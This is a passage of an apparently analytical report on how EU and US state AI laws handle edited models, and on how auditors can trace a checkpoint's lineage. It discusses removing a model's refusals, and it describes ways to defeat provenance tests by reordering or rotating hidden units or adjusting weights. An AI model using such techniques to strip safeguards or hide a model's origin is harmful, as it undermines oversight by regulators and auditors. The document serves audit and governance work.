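The best textual support for a duty to describe the edit itself is in one of the Act's recitals, which guide interpretation but create no duties on their own. According to *Recital 109 Proportionality of monitoring measures by the AI Office*, the obligations that follow from modifying a model should be limited to the modification. For example, a provider would add "information on the modifications, including new training data sources" to the existing technical documentation.

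The word "including" makes data sources one part of the information the provider should add, so a provider who used no new data would still have to describe the modification. The Commission's general FAQ supports this reading, since it lists "the changes made" separately from the new training data. A merge, a fact edit and a refusal removal are all changes, however little data they use.

The recital is also general enough to cover a provider that edits its own model. If it applied only to downstream modifiers, it would be of little use for dataset-free edits, because they almost never meet the one-third criterion.

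Neither the recital nor the FAQ specifies how detailed the description has to be, so "We merged in another model" might be enough. An auditor could check that description by repeating the merge and comparing the result with the released file, but would need the exact version of each parent model, the merge formula and its settings, and a list of the layers affected. A provider could record these details in half a page, but nothing in Article 53 clearly requires it.

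### The public summary of training content

Every provider must also publish a summary of its training content using a mandatory template, which the European Commission released on 24 July 2025. The Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) describes the summary's main purpose as helping people exercise their legal rights, particularly copyright holders who want to know whether a developer used their work. The summary covers data from all stages of training, including alignment and fine-tuning, but gives only broad descriptions and size ranges.

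These ranges can hide a fine-tune. The model in the previous section was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so its provider would tick the box for more than 10 trillion tokens of text. Fine-tuning on another 10 million tokens would not change that answer. Providers must also name each "large" public dataset, meaning one that makes up more than 3% of all the public data used for that type of content. If public datasets supplied most of the 15 trillion tokens, the fine-tuning dataset would fall far below 3%, and the provider could describe it in general terms. But if the provider wrote a separate summary for the fine-tuned version, that summary would cover only the new data, and the same dataset would be large enough that the provider had to name it.

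Providers must disclose whether they trained on data from users of their products, but this part of the template excludes customer data used to fine-tune a model for specific purposes. A company that fine-tunes its hosted model on a customer's examples would therefore not report them there.

The template's "model dependencies" field is the most useful for merges. If a model results from modifying one or more general-purpose models already on the EU market, the provider must name them and link to their summaries where these exist. For the merged Llama model described earlier, someone with a provider's duties would name Llama 3.1 and Llama 3. A reader could then guess where the new abilities came from, but could not tell which checkpoint supplied the weight difference or how much of it the editor added. The provider would also not have to name a source model that had never been on the EU market,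 which might be true of a hobbyist's fine-tune or a company's unreleased checkpoint.

A modifier who becomes a provider summarises only the training content used for the modification. A merge may use none, so its summary could contain only the names of the parent models and any available links. Distillation also transfers abilities from another model, but it requires more disclosure because the parent model's outputs count as synthetic training data. The provider must name the parent if it is on the market and otherwise give some information about it.

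It is debatable whether the text used in a fact edit is training content. The Commission excludes material that a model merely processes during operation, such as documents retrieved to answer a question, unless the model "actively learns" from it. A model arguably learns from the sentence in a fact edit, because the editor uses that sentence to calculate new weights that store the fact. The case is weaker for the background text behind MEMIT's statistics, which is used to keep existing knowledge from changing. The contrasting prompts used for refusal removal fall between the two. A cautious provider might report all of this text under "other sources of data", but few probably would.

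### When the summary has to change

An edit may change a model's behaviour a great deal without changing the summary. Under point 29 of the notice, a provider updates the summary after further training its model "on additional data that requires an update of the content". The update is due every six months, or sooner if the new data makes a materially significant difference to the summary. The European Commission's FAQ on the template describes the same trigger.

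A provider has no additional data to report if it removes refusals from its own model by direct calculation, or if it merges two of its own checkpoints whose training data the summary already covers. Under point 30, one summary can cover several versions of a model if its content would be identical for each and the provider lists the versions. An edited release might therefore add only a version name to the summary, or nothing if the provider kept the old name.

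This rule is reasonable for a document about copyright, since a rightsholder gains nothing from learning that someone subtracted one direction from a weight matrix. But an auditor cannot infer from an unchanged summary that the weights have not changed.

Auditors have had few summaries to work with. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes an exhaustive search that found only five by 12 January 2026. None came from a major provider, although many major providers had released updated models since the duty to publish them began in August 2025. The Commission could not yet impose fines, so the number may have risen since.

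### The open-source exemption

Providers of free and open-source models do not have to keep the technical documentation or supply information to companies that build on the model. To qualify, they must use a licence that allows anyone to access, use, modify and distribute the model, and must publish its weights and information on its architecture and use. The Commission adds in its general FAQ that they may not monetise the model. Exempt providers still need a copyright policy and a public summary of training content.

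The exemption waives the documents in which a provider would describe a dataset-free edit, such as a merge or a refusal removal. The summary is still required, but these edits may not affect it. Most third parties who edit these models don't have to document their changes either, and voluntary records don't make up for this very well. Blankvoort and colleagues cite an analysis of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing model weights, that found only 44.2% of models had a model card, the usual description page.

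If a provider replaces an open model with an edited version and the weights of both are available, an auditor can compare them without asking anyone. The comparison may reveal more about an edit that removed refusals than Annex XI documentation would. But the open-source exemption does not require the provider to keep the earlier weights online, so an auditor who did not save a copy may have no reference model.

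The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. A company that publishes the weights of such a model must keep the full documentation and meet the additional duties for assessing and reducing risk.

### Reassessing a model with systemic risk

For these models, the code of practice bases the need for new documentation on changes in the model and its risks, whether or not the provider used new data. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), produced by working groups chaired by Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, requires signatories to send the AI Office a Model Report before release, explaining why the model's systemic risks are acceptable. Under Measure 7.6, they must update the report if they have reasonable grounds to believe that this explanation has been materially undermined.

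One example of such grounds is a material change in the model's capabilities, propensities (what it tends to do) or affordances (the tools and access it has). The drafters mention further post-training as a possible cause, but the wording covers any cause. Removing refusals changes how a model tends to respond to dangerous requests, so a signatory that released such a version of its own model would need to update the report. A merge that added substantial new abilities would also require an update, but an edit that only corrected the name of a prime minister would not.

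If a signatory deliberately changes a model in a way that calls for an updated report, it must complete that report and a full risk assessment before making the change available on the market. In the assessment, the signatory identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one, and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and starts again. It can reuse parts of earlier assessments that still apply. The AI Office must receive the updated report within five business days of its internal approval, or up to 15 business days after that deadline if the Office considers the signatory to be acting in good faith and has an interim report.

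Smaller edits may appear in the regular updates, because signatories must send a new report at least every six months for their most capable models. They can skip this if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed. The drafters left out the word "materially" here, so a modest edit to a company's best model could lead to an update within six months, unless another exception applies, such as when the company is about to release a more capable model.

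Several parts of the report could help someone reconstruct an edit. Signatories describe how they developed the model, how the versions on the market differ in risk and safeguards, and which topics the model should refuse. An updated report also includes a changelog, but this lists changes to the report itself and the reasons for them. A signatory could therefore note that it had repeated its safety tests without giving the mathematical operation that made this necessary.

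Much depends on whether the signatory notices an edit's effect and judges it material. Between full assessments, signatories run lighter tests at points they choose, which they can define by time, training compute or stage of development. If a signatory used only training compute, a merge or an edit calculated directly would never trigger a test. But it must describe and justify its choice in its safety framework, which the AI Office receives, so the Office could object.

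The code also covers edits by third parties. Signatories must make their safeguards robust enough for the way they release the model, including against fine-tuning attacks. For a company that publishes its weights, these attacks would include refusal removal. Signatories must also give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the version with the fewest safeguards, such as one trained only to be helpful, unless the model counts as similarly safe to an established one. Testing that version gives evaluators some idea of what an edited copy could do before anyone makes one.

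### What the Commission can demand

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. *Article 91*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, lets it ask a provider for the documentation described above, or for "any additional information" it needs to assess the provider's compliance. It could presumably ask for a list of every change to a released model's weights, including those made without training, if it explained why this mattered for compliance. Each request must state a legal basis, a purpose and a deadline, and providers risk a fine if their answers are incorrect, incomplete or misleading.

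If the information is insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model after consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states. It can also do so to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. Under *Article 92*, in the European Commission's edition, the Office may request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", but the article does not mention weights. An API is an interface for sending inputs to a hosted model and receiving its outputs.

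The Commission removed most of the doubt about weights with a more detailed regulation, which took effect on 10 August. Article 2 of the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lists "access to model weights" among the kinds of access that a request may cover, along with access to the hosting infrastructure and the ability to inspect and modify the system's state during an interaction. Access may extend to everything the provider's own employees can use, and the Commission can make the provider switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing. The Commission must specify the access it wants in each request, and that access must suit the purpose of the evaluation.

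The regulation does not mention earlier checkpoints, which an auditor would need as reference models. The Commission has a good argument that it can request them anyway. Under its guidelines, every version that a provider derives from one pre-training run is the same model, so an earlier checkpoint is part of the model under evaluation. The regulation also allows the Commission the same level of access as the provider's employees, who can often open old checkpoints. A provider could reply that the Commission needs only the current version to test for present risks. This would be convincing for an ordinary safety evaluation, but much less so for an investigation into whether the provider made an undocumented change.

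In practice, the checkpoint may no longer exist. The Commission has five years to fine a provider for a breach, starting from the day the breach ends if it is a continuing one, but the rules discussed here do not require the provider to keep the old weights for any of that time. If a company has edited another developer's unpublished model, the Commission would have to ask the original developer for the earlier version, and would need separate grounds to do so.

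Auditors outside the Commission have no right to use these powers themselves. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out an evaluation, after checking for ties to the provider over at least the previous 12 months. The experts must keep what they see confidential. Appointment by the Commission appears to be the only way under these powers for an outside auditor to examine a closed model's weights without the provider's consent.

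In urgent cases, the Commission can temporarily keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings. It can do this if it finds an apparent breach and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest covered by the Act. For example, it might step in if a company were about to release a heavily edited model without the required risk assessment.

### How the Commission has used its powers so far

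In the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office calls technical compliance dialogues with providers its "first tool of choice" and says it plans to use formal powers where these are not enough. It has held such dialogues since 2025 with providers of the most advanced models, most of whom have signed the code.

GRIP, a news service for compliance staff, reports in *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices* that the first formal requests for information went to more than 30 providers and dealt with security and copyright. As of early October 2026, there appears to be no public report of an evaluation under Article 92 or a demand for anyone's weights, so nobody yet knows how the Commission would handle a dispute over an earlier checkpoint.

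The AI Office would also need a reason to suspect an edit that the provider had not documented. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* describes a reporting channel for companies that build on general-purpose models and a secure tool for whistleblowers. These companies might notice when a hosted model starts behaving differently, but they can usually report only the change in outputs. An employee of the provider may know which weights changed and whether the old checkpoint still exists.

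## How American state laws treat modified models

The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois mostly require developers to publish documents about their most powerful models, and they penalize the largest companies for breaking the promises in those documents. They don't give regulators the European Commission's power to inspect a model's weights, and they have no equivalent of the EU's one-third criterion. A developer that changes its own model may have to publish a new report, but each large company writes its own test for when a change requires one.

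California passed the first of these laws, SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The full text is in the AGORA database of AI legislation as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) copy most of SB 53's definitions, and both take effect on 1 January 2027. A separate California law, AB 2013, covers training data and has no compute threshold. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have covered edited models much more fully, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

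To compare the state laws, suppose a company with more than $500 million in annual revenue trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and publishes the weights. The company later changes one fact in the model or removes its refusals, and releases the result. A stranger then makes the same edit to a downloaded copy and posts it publicly.

| Edit | SB 53, RAISE Act and SB 315 | AB 2013 | SB 1047 (vetoed) |
|---|---|---|---|
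| Fact edit by the company | A new report only if the company's own criteria call for one | Nothing for a single fact | The company answers for the edited copy |
| Refusal removal by the company | Probably a new report, and possibly a breach of the company's own safety framework | Public documentation of the data used | The same |
| Fact edit by the stranger | Nothing from the stranger | Nothing for a single fact | The company has to plan for such copies before release |
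| Refusal removal by the stranger | Nothing from the stranger, but the company should consider the risk before release | Public documentation of the data the stranger used | The same |

### What the compute count includes

All three frontier laws define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The 8-billion-weight model from the earlier example is below the 10²⁶ threshold by a factor of about 140, so these laws do not apply to any edit of it.

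The count of operations covers the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". A company that trained a model with 9.5 × 10²⁵ operations and then used another 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning would therefore pass the 10²⁶ threshold and have a frontier model. An edit made by direct calculation also counts if it is material, but it adds almost nothing. Running 51,200 tokens through even a trillion-weight model to calculate an edit takes about 10¹⁷ operations, a billionth of the threshold.

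The state laws are harder to apply to merged models. If a developer merges two of its own models, each trained with 6 × 10²⁵ operations, the result exceeds the threshold only if both training runs count. The EU guidelines count both. The state laws refer only to "the original training run" and to changes made to "a preceding foundation model". Because both phrases are singular, a developer has some basis for leaving out one parent model's training compute.

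The first version of New York's RAISE Act went further, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). It also covered any model distilled from a frontier model, and it set a cost threshold of $100 million for models trained directly. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version on 19 December 2025 and an amendment removing both provisions on 27 March 2026. A small model trained on a frontier model's outputs now counts as a frontier model only if its own training uses more than 10²⁶ operations. An edited copy of a frontier model remains a frontier model because the compute used to train the original still counts.

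### Whether the editor becomes a frontier developer

The main duties fall on frontier developers, so the stranger in the example has those duties only if the edit makes them a frontier developer. In California and New York, a frontier developer is someone who has trained or started to train a frontier model, and who has used or intends to use enough computing power to meet the definition, which is about a billion times what the stranger used.

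The California legislature probably did not intend editors to inherit the compute used in the original training run, although the definition of a frontier developer refers back to a compute count that includes that run. If they did inherit it, anyone who fine-tuned a frontier model for an afternoon would have to publish reports as a frontier developer, and the legislature said it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) likewise concludes that companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers. That list omits companies that change the weights, but the same reasoning should protect them if the change is small.

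The answer is less clear for a company that does a lot of further training. Suppose it downloads a model trained with 8 × 10²⁵ operations and adds 3 × 10²⁵ of its own. The total is 1.1 × 10²⁶, so the resulting model passes the 10²⁶ threshold. Davis Polk's *New York Joins California* implies the same, because it counts both the original training and later fine-tuning of a preceding model. But neither company used 10²⁶ operations itself. The original developer never made a frontier model, and the second company can argue that it did not use enough compute to be a frontier developer. That argument would be weaker in Illinois, where the definition is shorter and omits the words about what "the person has used".

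The original developer still has some responsibility for what other people do with its model. Under all three laws, deploying a model includes making it available to others for modification, and catastrophic risk includes foreseeable risks from deployment. (The laws define a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from one incident of certain kinds, such as help with a biological weapon.) A large company that publishes weights should therefore consider, before release, what people could do with a copy that no longer refuses harmful requests. If something goes wrong, New York's law does not stop the company from arguing that someone else was responsible, such as the person who removed the refusals.

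### When a modified frontier model needs a new report

A frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. None of the three laws defines this term. Instead, each requires large frontier developers (those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including affiliates) to publish a frontier AI framework that describes how they manage catastrophic risk. The framework must cover how the developer decides when a model has changed enough to need a new report. Only New York requires it to cover this "in detail".

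An auditor has to read the company's framework before judging whether an edit needed a report. If the framework covers only new dangerous capabilities, the company could argue that removing refusals doesn't need a report, but it clearly does if the framework also covers changes to safeguards. An edit to a single fact would not need a report under any sensible criterion.

Removing refusals could also put the company in breach of its own framework, whether or not the new version was "substantially modified". The framework must describe the measures the company takes to reduce catastrophic risk, and these are likely to include refusing dangerous requests. California can fine the company up to $1 million per violation, and New York and Illinois up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company that only just counts as large, $3 million is about 0.6% of a year's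 revenue.

Even when a report is due, it does not have to describe the edit. All frontier developers must list the model's release date, supported languages, kinds of output, intended uses and any general restrictions on use, as well as the company's website and a way to contact it. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the involvement of outside evaluators and other steps taken under the framework. None of these items requires a developer to name the parent model or disclose the method, data or compute used to change it. A reader might see that a new version has different restrictions and a new risk assessment without learning that the company had changed a few matrices. Illinois also requires large developers to provide the summaries in machine-readable form, to help others verify claims about a model, but this does not require them to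 disclose anything more about the edit.

Frontier developers with less revenue must also publish transparency reports, but they do not need a framework, so they have no published test for what counts as a substantial modification. The penalties for failing to publish apply only to large developers.

A company does not have to report on versions it keeps to itself or gives to others mainly for developing or evaluating the model. It can therefore make a copy that does not refuse requests and give it to outside evaluators without announcing it. If a large developer uses such a copy internally and assesses the catastrophic risk of doing so, it must send the state a summary of the assessment, usually every three months. The states keep these summaries confidential.

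### Unauthorised changes to weights

The frontier laws directly address changes to weights in two places. A large developer's framework must cover how the developer protects unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. If unauthorised modification of a frontier model's weights leads to death or bodily injury, the developer must also report it as a critical safety incident. The deadline is 15 days after discovery in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois, but the developer must report to the authorities sooner if lives are at immediate risk.

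These provisions would matter if, say, an employee secretly edited a model to give bad medical advice. But if the company found the edit before anyone was harmed, this definition would not apply, and the company would usually not have to report it. The provisions are also poorly suited to edits to published weights, because the framework requirement covers only unreleased weights, and a stranger who edits a downloaded copy under a licence that permits modification has authorisation.

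### Training data and "substantial modification" under AB 2013

California's AB 2013 applies to people the frontier laws leave out. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Generative artificial intelligence*, it has been in force since 1 January 2026 and covers generative AI offered to the public in California, whether free or paid. A developer must post documentation about the data it used to train a system on its website, and must do so again before releasing a substantial modification. Anyone who substantially modifies a system for public use also counts as a developer.

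AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024) defines a substantial modification as an update to a system that "materially changes its functionality or performance, including the results of retraining or fine tuning". The definition therefore depends on what the system does, and retraining is one example of a change. Pillsbury's *California Legislature Passes Generative AI Training Data Transparency Bill* warns that businesses that retrain or fine-tune an existing model could be covered. The definition is wide enough to also include those who edit weights by calculation.

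Removing a model's refusals should meet this test, since the model then does something it was trained not to do. Editing a single fact should not meet it, although a developer that changed ten thousand facts would have a harder time arguing that performance was materially the same. This test suits weight edits better than the EU's one-third criterion, because a one-minute edit can qualify if it changes the model enough.

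The documentation the law requires is all about data. The developer must give the sources or owners of its datasets, the number of data points (which can be a range), the data's copyright and licensing status, and the dates it first used the data, among other things. Someone who merged two models without using any data would therefore have to publish documentation with almost nothing in it, and the law doesn't clearly require them to name the models.

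The documentation that AB 2013 requires could reveal that a model was edited to remove refusals. The law's definition of training includes testing and validating as well as fine-tuning. An editor who ran a few hundred harmful prompts through the finished model to check that it answered them would arguably have to describe those prompts, even if the calculation used to remove refusals did not itself count as training. The editor must also explain how each dataset serves the system's intended purpose, which would be difficult to do honestly without revealing that the purpose was to stop refusals.

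Few such editors are likely to comply. Conventus Law, a legal news site, notes that the law provides no compliance mechanism and doesn't define the "high-level" summary it requires. Someone who uploads models under a pseudonym may not have a website to post the documentation on, and a Californian who wanted to complain would first have to find out who they were.

### What SB 1047 would have covered

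SB 1047 came much closer to addressing edits made without training. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) reproduces the text. It would have applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million, and to "covered model derivatives", which included:

- unmodified copies
- copies with "post-training modifications unrelated to fine-tuning"
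- some fine-tuned copies
- copies combined with other software

The bill defined fine-tuning as adjusting a model's weights "by exposing it to additional data". It defined a post-training modification as any change to the model's capabilities by any means, and its examples included removing safeguards against misuse. A merge needs no new data, so it would have produced a derivative without fine-tuning. On the most natural reading, so would refusal removal, since the bill listed the removal of safeguards separately from fine-tuning. But refusal removal exposes the model to contrasting prompts and then adjusts its weights, so it arguably fits the bill's definition of fine-tuning.

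That objection would have mattered because the bill defined derivatives oddly. A fine-tuned copy was a derivative only if the fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. Read literally, this left out cheap fine-tuning. Someone who removed refusals by calculation would have made a derivative, while someone who got the same result with a $500 fine-tune might not have. This was probably a mistake, since there is no obvious reason to treat the more common method more leniently.

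The original developer had most of the duties for derivatives. Before training a covered model, it had to write a safety protocol that described how its tests would assess the risks of post-training modifications. Before release, it had to take reasonable care to prevent both the model and its derivatives from causing critical harm, such as mass casualties from a chemical weapon. Anyone else who modified the model counted as a developer only if they fine-tuned it with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost above $10 million.

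The bill also required reasonable care to ensure, as far as possible, that the actions of models and their derivatives could be "accurately and reliably attributed to them". This could have pushed developers towards methods for tracing edited copies back to their source. SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 contain no such duty and also leave out the word "derivative". Their only wording that singles out edits made without fine-tuning is the phrase "other material modifications" in the compute count.

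### What Illinois auditors will check

California's SB 1047 would have required annual third-party audits from 2026. The state left them out of SB 53, as the law firm ZwillGen points out, and New York's law doesn't require them either. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes Illinois as the third state to regulate large AI developers in this way and the first of them to require an independent audit. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* also finds no equivalent requirement in the California or New York laws.

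A large frontier developer must hire an outside auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as one, whichever is later. The auditor must have experience working with technical experts in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the audit's result.

The auditor checks whether the developer complied with Section 10 of the Act, which sets rules on frameworks, transparency reports, summaries of internal risks and misleading statements. Section 10 requires the developer to follow its own framework, so the auditor also checks whether the developer kept the promises it made there. The Act does not require the auditor to examine the weights or give an opinion on whether the model is safe. Incident reporting is covered in Section 15, so the auditor is not directly responsible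 for checking whether the developer reported an unauthorised change to its weights.

An auditor could still learn a good deal about edits, but the audit's value depends heavily on how specific the company made its framework. To check whether the company applied its test for substantial modification, the auditor would need a list of released versions and a description of how they differ. If the company promised in its framework to compare each model's file hash with that of the version it had tested, the auditor could ask to see those comparisons. If it promised only to restrict access to unreleased weights, the auditor could check only permissions and logs.

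The Act gives the auditor access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the Act, but does not mention weights. An auditor could argue that checkpoints are materials, and that inspecting them is necessary if the developer claims that two versions are practically the same. The developer could reply that test results and change records are enough to check compliance, and that giving an outsider the weights would be a security risk.

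The auditor has the better argument when the records are missing or inconsistent, since there may be no other way to check the claim. The developer can address the security objection under the Act by requiring the auditor to work on its premises and forbidding copying or note-taking. It could also compute the weight difference on its own machines while the auditor watched. But it would need to have kept the earlier checkpoint, and the Act requires it to keep only documents: the audit report for as long as a frontier model is deployed plus five years, and the unredacted versions of published documents for five years.

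The auditor's report must state whether the company substantially complied, explain any material deviations, assess the company's internal controls, and describe the audit's method and the kind of information reviewed. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. Unless the company redacts the description of the method, outsiders should at least be able to tell whether the auditor looked at any weights.

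### How these rules could change

The Trump administration has pressed for federal legislation to replace differing state AI laws. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a frontier developer and a federal agency. When New York passed its law, the law firm Davis Polk considered it unclear how federal policy would affect state AI laws.

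Compliance with federal rules could also satisfy some state requirements without displacing the state laws. California and New York can let developers meet their incident-reporting duties by following an equivalent federal standard. Illinois can accept a federal standard in place of its whole Act, but only if that standard requires independent audits at least roughly as strict as its own. A federal law that covered only incident reporting would therefore leave Illinois's audit requirement in place unless Congress expressly or impliedly overrode it.

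The states may revise the rules. By 1 January 2027 and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. It must consider whether parties other than the developer can verify that a definition applies. Training compute is hard for outsiders to verify, because someone with a downloaded checkpoint can measure how much the weights have changed but cannot tell from them how many operations the training took.

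New York can address modified models without a new statute because the RAISE Act creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can write rules and consider further reporting requirements. The office could, for example, define "substantially modified" or ask developers to report a hash of each released checkpoint, but it would have to show that this served the Act's aims of safety and transparency.

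## Establishing which model a checkpoint came from

If New York asked developers to report a hash of each released checkpoint, the simplest check would be to hash a downloaded file and compare the result with the published value. A match identifies the checkpoint exactly. If the values differ, or nobody published one, the auditor has to work out from the weights which earlier model the checkpoint came from.

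### What a hash and a signature prove

The hash function SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a string of 64 characters. The same file always produces the same string, and nobody knows how to construct a different file that produces it. If the checkpoint's string matches the one from the publisher's file, the auditor has an exact copy of that file.

A hash mismatch can't show what changed in the weights, because changing one weight out of eight billion flips about half the bits of the hash, just as changing all of them does. The weights may even be identical, since saving the same numbers in another file format also changes the hash. The auditor can check for this by loading both files and subtracting one set of weights from the other. If the weights are identical, ΔW is zero everywhere.

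A hash alone doesn't show who published it. Someone who can replace the model on a download page can probably replace the hash beside it. Publishers solve this with a digital signature, which they create with a private key and anyone can check with the matching public key. An attacker without the private key can't forge the publisher's signature on an altered file.

Models usually come as several files, including the settings and the tokenizer (which splits text into tokens). Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a standard format for signing them together. OpenSSF is the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body. The publisher lists each file with its hash in a manifest and signs the whole manifest. The auditor then takes three steps:

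1. Decide whether to trust the identity behind the signature.
2. Check that the signature is valid for the manifest.
3. Hash the files on disk and compare each result with the manifest.

Publishers can sign models with their own long-lived keys, but anyone who steals a key can sign anything with it. Google recommends Sigstore, a free service that ties each signature to an online login and records it in a public log. The log could help an auditor who suspects that a provider quietly replaced an open model. If the provider signed both versions this way, the log would hold both signatures.

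A valid signature proves who made a claim, but the claim can still be false. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) distinguishes claims about a file's integrity, the process that produced it, and properties such as a test score. Anyone can sign any of these. For example, someone who removes a model's refusals can sign the result, and the signature will verify under that person's name. An insider could also alter a model after training and before the company signs it, so the Coalition recommends signing as early as possible and again at publication.

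People who modify a model and want to be open about their changes can sign the new version and link it to the signed original. A chain of such signatures would let an auditor trace the model's whole lineage without analyzing its weights. But in September 2025 the signing software did not yet support signed claims about how a model was made, so this was still mostly a plan.

### How far signing has spread

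*Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first stable version of the model-signing software in April 2025. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has used the software's format to sign all its own models in NGC, its model catalogue, since March 2025.

Kaggle, Google's model hub, tried a more automatic approach, described in OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025). When someone uploaded a model, the hub signed it under that person's account and labeled it "signed". This makes it harder to pass off a model as Meta's, but a stranger's altered copy would also get the label, so users still have to check which account signed it. OpenSSF calls the work both an integration and an experiment, so it is unclear how many Kaggle models have signatures.

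Technical reports are a poor guide to whether developers use provenance methods. NVIDIA signs the models in its own catalogue, but its Nemotron-Nano report is one of those in which Casper and colleagues found no mention of such methods.

### Watermarks

A developer can also hide a watermark in the weights before release. Some watermarks are faint patterns of noise spread across the weights, and others are unusual behaviours that appear only in response to a secret input. Unlike a hash, a watermark can survive some changes to the model, so it could link an edited copy to its source. An auditor can check a behavioural watermark without access to the weights.

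Ordinary edits often erase watermarks. Casper and colleagues cite evaluations in which quantisation, fine-tuning, merging or pruning made watermarks meant to identify a model's output undetectable. Some watermarks are more robust but can still fail after distillation or several edits in a row, and there is no standard benchmark for such combinations. A surviving watermark is useful evidence of origin, but a missing one proves little, because the editor may have destroyed it or the developer may never have added one. Nobody can now add watermarks to the copies of older models that people have already downloaded.

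### Why similarity does not prove inheritance

If a checkpoint has no signature or watermark, an auditor might look for a known model that resembles it. Similar outputs are weak evidence that the checkpoint was derived from that model's weights, because a model distilled from another can imitate it without reusing any of its weights.

Similar weights are better evidence, but they can also mislead. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) reports a cosine similarity of 0.158, rather than 0, between the weights of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, which different companies trained independently.

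Someone can also make a true copy look unrelated to the original. Many of a language model's weights are in blocks with two main matrices, one that feeds several thousand hidden units and one that reads from them. If someone reorders the hidden units and rearranges both matrices to match, the model computes exactly the same outputs, but an entry-by-entry comparison finds almost nothing in common. Thakur and Khoury did this to fine-tuned versions of four public models and removed more than 93% of their raw similarity to the base models. A lineage test therefore needs to measure a property that descendants inherit, that independently trained models lack, and that reordering doesn't change.

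### Centred residual signatures

The method in *Training Leaves Traces* starts by multiplying the two matrices in each block. Reordering the hidden units doesn't change the product. In one common type of network, neither does doubling the weights going into a unit and halving those coming out.

The product still contains a pattern that unrelated models share. Each block adds a correction to its input, and training tends to make the product's diagonal entries unusually large in magnitude and mostly negative. A test based on this pattern alone did slightly worse than guessing, so the method removes it by subtracting the average diagonal entry from each diagonal entry. For example, if a product has the rows (−3, 1) and (0, −1), the average is −2, and subtracting it gives the rows (−1, 1) and (0, 1).

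The auditor compares these remainders between two models, finds the best match for each block, and averages the cosine similarities. A score near 1 suggests common ancestry, and one near 0 suggests none. The test needs both sets of weights but no data, and the models must have the same number of layers and the same width.

Thakur and Khoury tested the method on small GPT-2-style models with about 30 million weights. All 21 edited descendants scored at least 0.855 against their sources, and none of the 24 unrelated pairs, which included distilled models, scored above 0.004. Centring cut the average similarity between independent models from 0.027 to 0.0015, but the uncentred products also classified every pair correctly.

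The results for public models are more persuasive. Meta's chat version of Llama 2 7B scored 0.995 against the original, and the Vicuna chatbot scored 0.996. CodeLlama, which Meta trained much further on code, scored 0.336. Seven models that had the same architecture but were trained separately scored 0.0004 or less.

This is strong evidence for these models, but it doesn't establish a low false positive rate in general. The rule calls two models related if they score higher than every independent model available for comparison. With seven such models, it guarantees only that the chance of a false match is at most one in eight. An auditor would need 99 to guarantee at most 1%, and few architectures have that many independently trained models. Judging by the gap between 0.336 and 0.0004, a false match seems much less likely than one in eight, but the rule doesn't guarantee this.

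An editor who knows the test could also try to defeat it. In a small network, Thakur and Khoury adjusted the weights until the score fell to that of an unrelated model, which increased the network's loss (its prediction error) by only 1.5%. They did not try this on a large language model.

Rotation may be an easier attack. An editor could destroy the signature by rotating the lists of numbers that pass between blocks and adjusting every matrix to compensate. Models such as Llama rescale each number by its own learned factor, but an editor can multiply those factors into the next matrix and set them all to 1. Rotation then leaves the outputs unchanged, although the paper argues that the rescaling would make them change. An auditor should be suspicious of a checkpoint in which all these factors are exactly 1.

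### Testing whether knowledge changed along with the weights

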